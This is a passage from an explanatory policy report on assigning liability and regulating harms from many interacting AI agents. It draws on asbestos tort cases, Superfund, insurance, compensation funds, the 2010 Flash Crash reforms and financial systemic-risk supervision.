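British courts faced a related problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had carelessly exposed the same workers to asbestos, and doctors could not tell whose fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

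Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Suppose a worker was exposed to asbestos at the same rate for ten years at one careless employer and thirty years at another that has since gone bankrupt. Under *Barker*, the worker would recover a quarter of the loss. Within months, Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma only, through the Compensation Act 2006, which makes every responsible employer liable for the whole loss.

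A comparable AI case might involve a leaked medical record. If three firms' agents each stored the record carelessly and a thief copied it from one of them, each firm would have increased the same risk. But British judges created the *Fairchild* exception because of a limit in medical science, and they have mostly limited it to asbestos diseases. They may be less willing to use it where the only obstacle is that nobody kept logs.

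| Rule | What the injured person must show | What each defendant pays |
|---|---|---|
| *Summers* | Everyone who was careless is in court, and at least one of them did it | The whole loss |
| *Sindell* | Interchangeable products, and makers of a substantial share in court | Its market share |
| *Fairchild*, with the 2006 Act | The defendant carelessly increased the risk of mesothelioma | The whole loss |
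| *Barker*, outside the 2006 Act | The defendant carelessly increased the same kind of risk | Its share of the risk |

None of these rules makes a careful firm pay for negligence. The five energy firms' case doesn't require them, because the meters record each firm's contribution.

#### Mapping the chain

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for cases where investigators can reconstruct at least part of what happened. A court would treat an agent's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. It would then draw a graph of how people, firms and AI systems affected one another, and use it to divide blame among developers, deployers and users.

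In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks "CreatorBot" for a report on market trends, and it launches "ScraperBots" that copy large amounts of protected material. They argue that the agents' autonomy shields the humans involved from liability. That is less true in California, where AB 316 has removed autonomy as a defence.

A graph can only organise existing evidence. In the penicillin case, it would have two possible arrows leading to the deletion and no way to choose between them. In the transformer case, it would have five equal arrows, and comparing the firms' safety features would be more useful. If four firms had built in a limit on simultaneous charging and one had not, the court would have a reason to treat the fifth differently.

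### When nobody was careless

Suppose all five energy firms took every precaution a court could reasonably expect. Then the patient can't win a negligence claim, even after showing what caused the blackout. Legislators could make the firms strictly liable instead.

Superfund, the 1980 US law on contaminated land, can make a site's owners and operators liable for clean-up costs, along with those who arranged for the disposal of the waste and some who transported it. They are liable regardless of fault, and one party may have to pay for everything unless there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

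The Supreme Court accepted a fairly rough division of liability in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway v. United States* (2009). A chemical distributor had contaminated its own land and a neighbouring plot that it leased from two railways. The trial judge calculated the railways' share by multiplying the plot's share of the site (19%), the lease's share of the distributor's years in business (45%), and the share of the contamination that came from the chemicals spilled on the plot (about two-thirds). The result was about 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for errors.

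Household meter data would be a better basis for dividing the energy firms' contributions. But the patient's injury, unlike a clean-up bill, is indivisible, so legislators would have to write a formula into the law.

The formula for dividing the €900,000 would affect how firms behave. If the five firms split it equally, each would owe €180,000. To keep the load at 1,000 kW, each would have to limit its agents to 70 kW. If only one firm did so, the load would still reach 1,320 kW, and under an equal split that firm would still owe €180,000. If each firm instead paid in proportion to the load its agents added, that firm would owe about €94,000, because its agents would have added 70 of the extra 670 kW. Each firm would then have a reason to cut back even if it expected its rivals not to.

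*Burlington Northern* also shows a limit of strict liability. Shell had sold chemicals to the distributor and knew that some of them spilled on delivery, but the Court held that Shell had not arranged for their disposal because it had not intended the spills. A company that sells a model knowing that some customers' agents will cause accidents could make a similar argument, unless the statute names model companies.

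Superfund disputes were also expensive. A 1992 study by the research organisation RAND found that legal and other transaction costs made up 88% of what insurers spent on Superfund claims. Disputes over AI agents might be cheaper if each firm's share can be determined from meters or logs, and at least as expensive if it can't.

#### Insurance

Compulsory insurance would make sure money is available, but insurers depend on losses being mostly independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a €100,000 claim. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than about €13 million. But if every firm's agent runs on the same model and they all fail together, the insurer will owe nothing in most years and €1 billion about once a century, which would bankrupt it if it had €20 million in reserve.

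Some insurers have started to exclude AI risks, partly for this reason. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from an AI provider's mistake. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

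These exclusions are broader than the problem of correlated losses, since they can remove cover for one chatbot's mistake as well as for a failure across thousands of firms. Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors, but a law that made insurance compulsory would probably need a cap on each insurer's losses or a government guarantee for losses above some level.

#### Compensation funds

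A fund can compensate victims even when no one can identify a defendant. In the UK, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on motor insurers to compensate victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. Since 2014, a similar levy has funded payments to people with mesothelioma who can't trace a former employer or its insurer. The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for robots in 2017, but neither became EU law.

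For home-energy agents, a levy of €1 a year on each of 900,000 homes would cover the patient's loss. The patient would not have to prove who was at fault or that any one firm's load was necessary to cause the blackout. But under a flat levy, a firm that staggers its charging would pay as much as one that doesn't, so the levy would do little to prevent another blackout. A levy based on each fleet's load when prices are low would be fairer, and the meters already collect the data.

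Whoever sets up a fund also has to decide which harms it covers. If it covers only harm from AI agents, the ventilator patient gets €900,000, while a neighbour with the same injury after a storm gets nothing. Someone must then show that agents caused the power cut, which could bring back the disputes over causation the fund was supposed to avoid.

Funds may be most useful when an agent has no identifiable owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to sort AI systems as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether someone answers for them. The proposal calls dangerous systems without an accountable owner "wolves". Farrar's real-world example, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, fits poorly because OpenAI launched the agents and was easy to identify. If a wolf caused the harm, its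 owner would not be paying the levy, so the money would have to come from owners who had registered their agents, or from the companies that supply models and computing power.

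## How did regulators respond to the 2010 Flash Crash, and did it work?

After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US regulators concentrated on stopping the next crash while it was happening, whereas lawsuits and compensation funds help people only after a harm. They made exchanges pause trading when prices move too far too fast, no matter whose programs caused the move. They also required brokers and exchanges to check their own systems, and told the industry to build a single record of orders for shares and options. Several market emergencies have since tested these rules, so there is much better evidence about them than about any rule for AI agents.

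### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

Two US agencies oversee the markets involved, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, which are contracts to trade something at a set price on a later date. Their staffs published a joint report in September 2010, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the report's main account.

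The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company (Waddell & Reed, according to NBC5) began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, an earlier sale of that size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

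The first buyers included high-frequency firms, whose programs buy and resell within seconds and rarely hold large positions for long. These firms soon had as many contracts as they wanted and began selling to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

Trading of this kind could make the fund company's program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program, with its 9% target, would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast firms then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 60,000, the target would rise to 5,400, even though no new investors had come to buy. Volume is normally a fair guide to how much a market can absorb, but it was a poor one that afternoon.

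By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level. Computers at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only venue for E-minis, paused trading in them for five seconds because the next sales would have pushed the price outside a range set by the exchange. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could execute. An auction then set a new price, and the E-mini's price soon began to recover.

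The pause did not cover shares. Traders had already spread the fall by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares, and many share buyers had withdrawn too. Some orders to sell at any price were matched with stub quotes. These were bids as low as a cent that market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) posted only to satisfy a formal obligation. According to the SEC, Procter & Gamble fell about 36%, and another stock that had opened above $40 traded for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, but other exchanges kept trading them.

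By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back near their earlier levels. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds because their prices were at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. For a share that had been trading at $40, this meant cancelling a sale at $15 but not one at $17.

Cancelling trades also hurt some buyers. A trader who bought a share at $15 and resold it at $30, but whose purchase was then cancelled, still had to deliver a share and so had to buy another for about $40. Traders who fear this have a reason to stay out of a crash, when buyers are most needed.

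### The search for a culprit

In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" and mentioned bad economic news from Europe, a shortage of buyers and the large sale. The CFTC's chairman told Congress there was no suggestion that the seller had done anything wrong by entering the trade.

Researchers have disagreed even about how the seller's program traded. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Nanex, a market data company, which argued that the program never sold at the prices buyers were already bidding and only offered contracts for others to accept. They also cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. If Nanex is right, the program is harder to blame for pushing the price down.

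CME's records identify the account behind every trade, so Kirilenko and colleagues were able to count 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 traders in the E-mini that day. These firms and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

Unlike the slower market makers, the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices collapsed. They tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell from second to second, just as they had on the three previous days. A regulator who had tested one of their programs on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash. This makes the Flash Crash the best real counterpart to the transformer blackout, although the data cover only the E-mini and not the shares that fell furthest.

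In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home near Heathrow Airport. US authorities accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The CFTC alleged in its complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash. On the day of the crash, his program had placed large sell orders for more than two hours, but he switched it off at about 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall.

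Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, examined that day's trading down to the millisecond. They found it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, or that the crash was a foreseeable result of them, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. They blamed market conditions and a large sell order executed in a particularly disruptive way, which broadly supports the joint report.

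Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The original 22 charges carried a maximum of 380 years in prison, but in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had helped the government considerably. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that officials used his information to reprogram their detection software, and that prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing.

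His plea established that he broke the law, but not that he caused the crash. Even if his orders contributed to it, the fund company's sale and the fast firms' trading did too.

### Checks by brokers

By the time of Sarao's arrest, US regulators had already adopted or approved their main reforms. Each gives duties to particular parties:

| Reform | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
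| Rule 15c3-5 (2010) | Brokers | Check orders before they reach an exchange |
| Limit Up-Limit Down (2012) | Exchanges and other trading venues | Keep each share's price within a band, and pause trading if necessary |
| Market-wide halts (revised 2012) | Exchanges and other trading venues | Stop all share trading after a large fall |
| Consolidated Audit Trail (2012) | Exchanges and brokers | Report orders to one database |
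| Regulation SCI (2014) | Exchanges, clearing houses and other key venues | Keep their systems reliable and report failures |

The SEC had proposed Rule 15c3-5 in January 2010, before the crash. Investors normally need a broker to reach an exchange, but some brokers let clients send orders directly under the broker's name without checking them. The rule ended this practice. Each broker must now control its own checks, which must block orders that exceed a client's credit limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify these checks every year.

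The SEC's rule is a fairly good rule for a single operator. Regulators can hold the broker to account even if they don't know who wrote the client's program. But it would probably have done little on 6 May 2010. The fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, could afford to, and split the sale into many smaller orders, so its orders would have looked normal, as would those of the fast firms. In any case, the rule wouldn't have applied to the sale, which was in futures, because it covers only shares and options.

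The rule suits cases in which one firm's own system fails. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest US share traders, installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, an obsolete function was reactivated and kept trading after customers' orders were filled. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

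Rule 15c3-5 had applied for about a year by then, so it doesn't prevent every such failure. In a 2013 order, the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate checks on orders leaving its system. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. Investigators could trace this failure to one server, whereas the Flash Crash had no comparable fault.

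### Price bands for individual shares

In June 2010 exchanges began pausing trading in large companies' shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The pauses were crude, because a single mistaken trade could trigger one and still go through. The Limit Up-Limit Down plan, which replaced them from April 2013, prevents trades at extreme prices. The exchanges wrote the plan together, and the SEC approved it.

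The plan sets a band around each share's recent price:

lower limit = reference price × (1 − p)

upper limit = reference price × (1 + p)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, and it changes only when a new average differs from it by at least 1%. For most of the day, p is 5% for large companies' shares and 10% for most others. It is larger for very cheap shares, and for large companies' shares in the last 25 minutes of trading.

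Suppose a large company's reference price is $40, so its shares can trade only between $38 and $42. Several firms' programs start selling at once, buyers withdraw, and the lowest offer falls to $38. No exchange may execute a trade below $38. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise the share's main exchange declares a pause of at least five minutes, which every other venue must observe, and then reopens trading with an auction.

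The rule works without anyone having to find out whose programs were selling. It also prevents sellers from moving to a venue that is still open, as they could in 2010. A separate rule from late 2010 requires market makers to keep their bids within a set distance of the best price, usually 8% for large companies, which ended penny stub quotes.

The bands limit how fast a share can fall, but not how far. If the $40 share lost 1% every minute, it would be worth about $22 after an hour. At any moment it would be only about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it would never reach the 5% limit.

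On 24 August 2015 the bands showed a more serious weakness. US shares opened sharply lower because of worries about China, and the rule paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and usually hold many other shares. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter, while the index was down only about 5% at its lowest.

Market makers value such a fund using the prices of its holdings, but trading in some of these shares had paused or had not yet opened. If paused shares make up 10% of a fund and a market maker fears that they will reopen 20% lower, it has to bid 2% less for the fund, even if nothing else has changed. If enough prices are missing, it may not bid at all. Pauses in some shares therefore contributed to pauses in the funds that held them, so the safeguard itself had created a harmful interaction. The exchanges later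 improved their reopening auctions and removed the extra-wide bands they had used just after the market opened.

### Halts for the whole market

US exchanges have had rules for market-wide trading halts since 1988, but the Flash Crash did not trigger them. A halt required the Dow Jones index to fall at least 10%, and it fell slightly less than that. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

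Under the revised rule, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., and for the rest of the day if it falls 20% at any time. The index was down about 8.6% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the revised rule would have halted trading.

The first real test came when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. Share prices fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and trading halted each time. CME stopped trading in share-index futures at the same times, so futures did not pause while shares kept trading, as they had in 2010.

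A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. But the exchanges were partly judging their own rule, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. On 16 March the market halted a second after the opening and still ended the day down about 12%. This doesn't really mean the halt failed, since a pause couldn't undo the pandemic's effect on what companies were worth.

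#### When a halt speeds up selling

Halts may also bring forward the selling they are meant to interrupt, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has borrowed heavily to buy shares and needs to reduce its holdings today. The index is down 6.5%. If the fund waits and the decline reaches 7%, it will be unable to sell for 15 minutes, and its losses may grow. It therefore sells immediately, and if other funds do the same, their sales trigger the halt.

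*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to analyse how the prospect of a trading halt affects the market. In the model, volatility rises as the price approaches the threshold for a halt, and the market becomes more likely to reach that threshold than it would be without a halt. The model does not show how large this effect is in practice, but China had an example in January 2016.

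China's new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January the market fell 5%, reopened after the halt, and reached 7% within minutes. On 7 January the same thing happened after about 15 minutes of trading in total, and regulators suspended the rule that night. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the corresponding gap in the United States, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

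For single shares, the results are mixed. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) used order data from the Nasdaq exchange to study the pauses introduced after May 2010. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price. But afterwards, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider.

### Keeping the exchanges' own systems working

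Price bands and halts work only if the exchanges' computers are working. In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which requires exchanges, clearing houses and some other venues to maintain enough capacity, test backup arrangements, correct failures and report them to the SEC promptly. It also covers the data processors that exchanges share.

Relying on those processors for a shared safeguard removes the gaps between venues, but a failure can affect all of them. On 3 June 2024, a software problem at one processor produced faulty price bands, which led to trading pauses in about 40 shares. Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares, worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at $185, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades.

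Regulation SCI does not cover brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed adding the largest brokers in 2023, then withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Europe's duties for trading firms

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018 and places more duties directly on firms that trade by algorithm. Article 17 requires them to tell regulators that they use algorithms, set limits that stop mistaken orders, and prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. More detailed rules require them to test an algorithm before using it, assess their controls every year, and have a "kill" function that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

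Article 48 requires trading venues to be able to halt trading after a large price move and to provide facilities for testing algorithms. Venues must also make firms label their orders to show which algorithm created each order and who initiated it. A regulator investigating a European crash could therefore look for one algorithm's orders rather than a whole firm's.

The duty not to contribute to a disorderly market comes unusually close to regulating how firms' algorithms interact. But a firm can't run its rivals' algorithms in its own tests. A venue can replay past orders, though a replay doesn't show how other firms' algorithms would have responded to the one being tested. European venues also set their own thresholds for trading halts, and Europe has no equivalent of the American market-wide halt.

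In 2015 the CFTC proposed similar rules for US futures, which would have required more firms that trade by algorithm to register and imposed detailed duties on them. It abandoned that plan in 2020 in favour of general principles that make the exchanges responsible for preventing and reducing disruption from electronic trading.

A trading error at Citigroup on 2 May 2022 tested the European approach. A trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, creating an order worth $444 billion. The UK had kept the MiFID II rules after leaving the EU, so Citigroup had to have controls against this kind of mistake. The controls blocked $255 billion of the order but let $189 billion through to a program that began selling it in small pieces.

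The program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by nearly 8%. A warning had listed 711 alerts, but the trader could dismiss it after seeing only the first 18. UK regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

The controls prevented most of the sale, and without them the damage could have been far greater. The $1.4 billion that was sold still disrupted several markets, partly because other traders and their programs reacted to the falling prices. Regulators could punish Citigroup for its mistake, but the bank's controls had no influence over how others responded.

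### One record of every order

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The SEC's main system for requesting data from brokers then covered completed trades but not orders that traders changed or cancelled, which investigators need to detect spoofing. Other records did include orders, but each covered only part of the market, and combining them was slow and prone to error.

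The new database follows an order from one firm to the next. Suppose an investor asks a broker to sell 10,000 shares. The broker sends 6,000 to an exchange and 4,000 to another broker, which sells 3,000 and cancels the rest. Each firm reports its own step with an identifier, and the database links the steps into one history. No firm has to know the whole route, so the database could in principle reveal an interaction that none of them saw.

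Accurate clocks are essential to establish the order of events, because a clock that is a second slow can make a reaction appear to come before its cause. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes a proposed federal requirement to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. At the peak of the Flash Crash, high-frequency firms traded about 1,900 E-minis a second, or nearly 100 in 50 milliseconds, so the exact order of some events would be uncertain even if the clocks met this standard.

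The audit trail has a larger gap, since it covers shares and options but not futures. It would have missed the E-mini sale, the rapid trading among fast firms and Sarao's orders. The CFTC can get that information from CME, as it did in 2010, but investigators would still have to combine two sets of records to follow a crash from futures into shares.

#### Cost and delay

The consolidated audit trail took much longer and cost much more than the SEC expected. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the industry's plan in 2016, but the exchanges reported full implementation only in July 2024. The SEC had estimated annual costs of about $55.8 million. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million.

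Trading activity explains much of the increase. The plan's forecast was about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database received 154 trillion events in 2024. If the two counts are roughly comparable, volume was more than ten times the forecast, while the cost per million records was about $1.60 in the 2025 budget, compared with about $3.80 in the SEC's estimate.

Firms also fought over who should pay for the audit trail. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that Citadel Securities and a trade group persuaded a federal court in July 2025 to invalidate the funding plan. The SEC approved cost savings that September. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes further cuts in March 2026, including shorter data storage and less processing. These cuts could make it harder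 to investigate trading that comes to light years later, as Sarao's did.

#### Names and privacy

The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail would have collected investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. Critics objected that this gave the government too much information about ordinary people and hackers an attractive target. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

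The SEC stopped requiring Social Security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and Americans' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete older personal data.

Investigators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across several brokers, but they have to ask the brokers for the customer's name. This seems a reasonable compromise for interaction harms, because investigators can look for the pattern first and request names only if somebody's conduct needs explaining. However, having to ask delays the authorities when they need to contact a trader during an emergency.

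#### The SEC's plan to take over

The audit trail, meant to help solve problems of shared responsibility, also developed one in its own management. The rule made the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory association jointly responsible for running it. Randall reports a long-standing complaint that this gave them poor incentives to control costs.

In an August 2026 letter published as *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wrote that investors and market participants wanted the agency to take more responsibility. On 20 November the SEC proposed to take over CAT from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report much the same data, but directly to the SEC or an organisation it chooses. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1, and Atkins expects the transition to last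 until late 2027.

Randall puts the savings at more than $100 million a year. That seems too high for a system with a 2026 budget of about $156 million, and the figure may include earlier cuts. A single owner should at least make clear who is responsible for the next overrun. But the system would then depend on Congress for funding, which Congress could cut for reasons unrelated to how well the system works.

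### How much depended on finding someone to blame

US regulators could act within weeks of the crash because a price band needs only a public price and an exchange that can refuse a trade. It works the same way whether the cause is fraud, a mistake or many normal programs interacting. If regulators had waited to identify a culprit, they would have waited almost five years for Sarao, and economists would still have disputed that he was to blame.

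The price bands and the ban on stub quotes have largely prevented penny trades like those of 2010, except when the safeguards themselves failed. They don't prevent the sudden selling that leads to such trades. The events of August 2015 and March 2020 suggest that regulators can interrupt a wave of selling, and sometimes slow its spread, but can't reliably prevent one.

The duties on individual firms depend on finding someone responsible. They work best against faults such as Knight's and Citigroup's, where one firm's records contain most of the explanation. The audit trail can help find such a firm, but a complete record may also show that many firms contributed and none broke a rule.

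None of these reforms compensates investors for losses in a crash when nobody is found liable. An investor who sold a $40 share for $17 in 2010 would have needed to prove that somebody was liable for the $23 loss. Under the current rules, the exchange would probably have blocked that sale, which is more useful to most investors than a right to sue.

Regulators also had unusual advantages. Orders for US shares pass through registered brokers to venues that the SEC supervises, and the SEC can require all those venues to stop trading at the same moment. No authority had similar control over the three energy firms, whose agents affected the transformer without going through a common exchange.

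## Can regulators supervise the whole system instead of each operator?

Financial regulators already supervise the whole system to some extent. Central banks look for losses that could spread from one institution to another or hit many at once. Regulators can also make a bank hold more capital because of the damage its failure would do to others, even if it has broken no rule. These methods depend on detailed data and strong legal powers, and no authority has both for AI agents in general.

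### How prudent banks can cause a crisis together

Systemic risk in finance is the risk that a whole financial system fails through links or common exposures among its parts. A loan from one bank to another is a link, because the lender loses money if the borrower fails. Banks have a common exposure if they own the same bonds, since they all lose money when the price falls, even if they have no dealings with each other. Similarly, the three energy firms' agents overloaded one transformer without any contact with each other.

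Suppose ten banks each own €100 billion of the same bond, bought with €95 billion of borrowed money and €5 billion of capital (shareholders' money). A rule requires capital of at least 5% of assets. The bond's price falls 1%, which leaves each bank with €99 billion of assets and €4 billion of capital, or about 4%. A bank can get back to 5% by selling €19 billion of bonds to repay debt.

Suppose also that every €100 billion of sales pushes the price down another 1%. If only one bank sells, the price falls about 0.2% and the bank ends up with capital of about 4.8%. A supervisor who checked only that bank's plan would probably approve it. If all ten banks sell to try to meet the safety rule, they cause a fire sale. The price falls 1.9% and each bank ends up at about 3.2%, worse off than before it sold. A second round of sales takes them to about 2.2%.

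British pension funds got into a similar spiral in September 2022. Many had borrowed against UK government bonds to match their assets to the pensions they would owe. When bond prices fell sharply after the government announced tax cuts, the funds had to raise cash quickly, so they sold the same bonds at the same time. The Bank of England stopped the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in less than three weeks, without first having to decide who was at fault.

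The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that banks and other investors could cause fire sales by reducing their risks at the same time. The 2026 report said that hedge funds cutting their borrowing helped push up French government bond yields, though the effect on other markets was limited.

### Measuring one firm's effect on the system

In *CoVaR* (2016), the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a way to measure how a firm's distress relates to losses across the system. They started from value at risk, the loss that a firm will not exceed with a given probability, such as in 99% of weeks. CoVaR is the same figure for the whole financial system, given the condition of one firm. Delta-CoVaR compares a week when that firm is in distress with an ordinary one:

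ΔCoVaR = CoVaR(system, if the firm's loss equals its 99% value at risk) − CoVaR(system, if the firm's loss equals its median)

For example, if the system's 99% loss is €20 billion when a bank has an ordinary week and €32 billion when the bank is in distress, the bank's delta-CoVaR is €12 billion. Another bank with the same value at risk could have a delta-CoVaR close to zero, so a regulator can't tell which bank is more dangerous to the system by looking only at each bank's own risk.

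Delta-CoVaR measures association, not causation. Suppose the electricity price drops on 2% of winter nights and the energy firms' agents draw nothing on other nights. When one firm's draw is at its 99th percentile, its agents draw 150 kW and the transformer carries 1,100 kW. When the firm's draw is at its median, the transformer carries 650 kW. Delta-CoVaR therefore puts the firm's effect at 450 kW, three times what its agents added, because its rivals' agents responded to the same price. A court could not fairly use that figure to divide damages, but a regulator could treat it as a warning that the fleets move together.

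Adrian and Brunnermeier also showed that splitting a large bank into identical smaller ones leaves each with the same CoVaR as the original when losses are measured as percentages, because the small banks all fail together. The same would be true of a thousand small firms whose agents all reacted alike, though a regulator that looked only for large firms would miss them. But estimating CoVaR requires a long record that includes some bad periods, and no such record exists for AI agents.

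### Three tools and what they require

#### System-wide stress tests

An ordinary stress test checks whether each bank could survive a given shock, while a system-wide test also examines what would happen if everyone responded to the shock at once. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, describes multi-round simulations in which participants learn of one another's actions and respond.

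The Bank of England completed a system-wide exercise in 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. It presented them with a severe hypothetical market shock and asked what they would sell and borrow, then went back to them with the combined results. The firms' answers conflicted, because some funds were counting on loans that banks did not intend to make.

This method would suit the three energy firms. In the first round, each would report that its agents would add 150 kW when the price dropped. The network company would add these figures to the homes' 650 kW, find the overload and ask the firms to plan again. No firm would have to reveal its code or run a rival's agents, so the exercise would avoid much of the joint evaluation gap. The method would be harder to use with agents based on language models, because a firm may not know what its agent would do until it runs the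 scenario, and the agent may act differently the next time.

#### Extra capital

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores the largest banks on their size, links to other institutions, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard it would be to replace their services. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital equal to 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge must fund another €10 billion of its assets with shareholders' money.

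The surcharge makes a bank's failure less likely and gives the bank a reason to become less important to the system. It doesn't do much about the risk from many small banks with the same investments, since none of them would score highly enough for it to apply.

#### Critical suppliers

Banks can also fail together because they depend on the same technology company. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The three European financial supervisory authorities use these registers to identify critical suppliers. Their first list, published in November 2025, has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

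The authorities can inspect these suppliers, demand information and recommend changes. If a supplier doesn't cooperate with an investigation, the authorities can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They cannot directly force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks stop using that supplier.

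In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical, and the financial regulators then oversee them. Breeden wrote in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the Treasury had designated none by 1 April 2026. A parliamentary committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

The UK regime covers risks from a supplier's failure or a disruption to its services. This fits an AI model that stops working for 200 banks at once, but not one that works normally and leads 200 banks' agents to sell the same bond, because the service was never interrupted. Supervisors could still use their knowledge of who depends on which model to decide whom to include in a stress test.

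| Tool | Data it needs | Legal powers it needs | Counterpart for the energy firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-wide stress test | Firms' holdings, debts and planned responses | Power to demand answers, or enough influence to get volunteers | Asking each firm how its agents will respond to a price drop |
| Capital surcharge | Balance sheets and loans between banks | Power to license banks and set their capital | A deposit that rises with each fleet's load at low prices |
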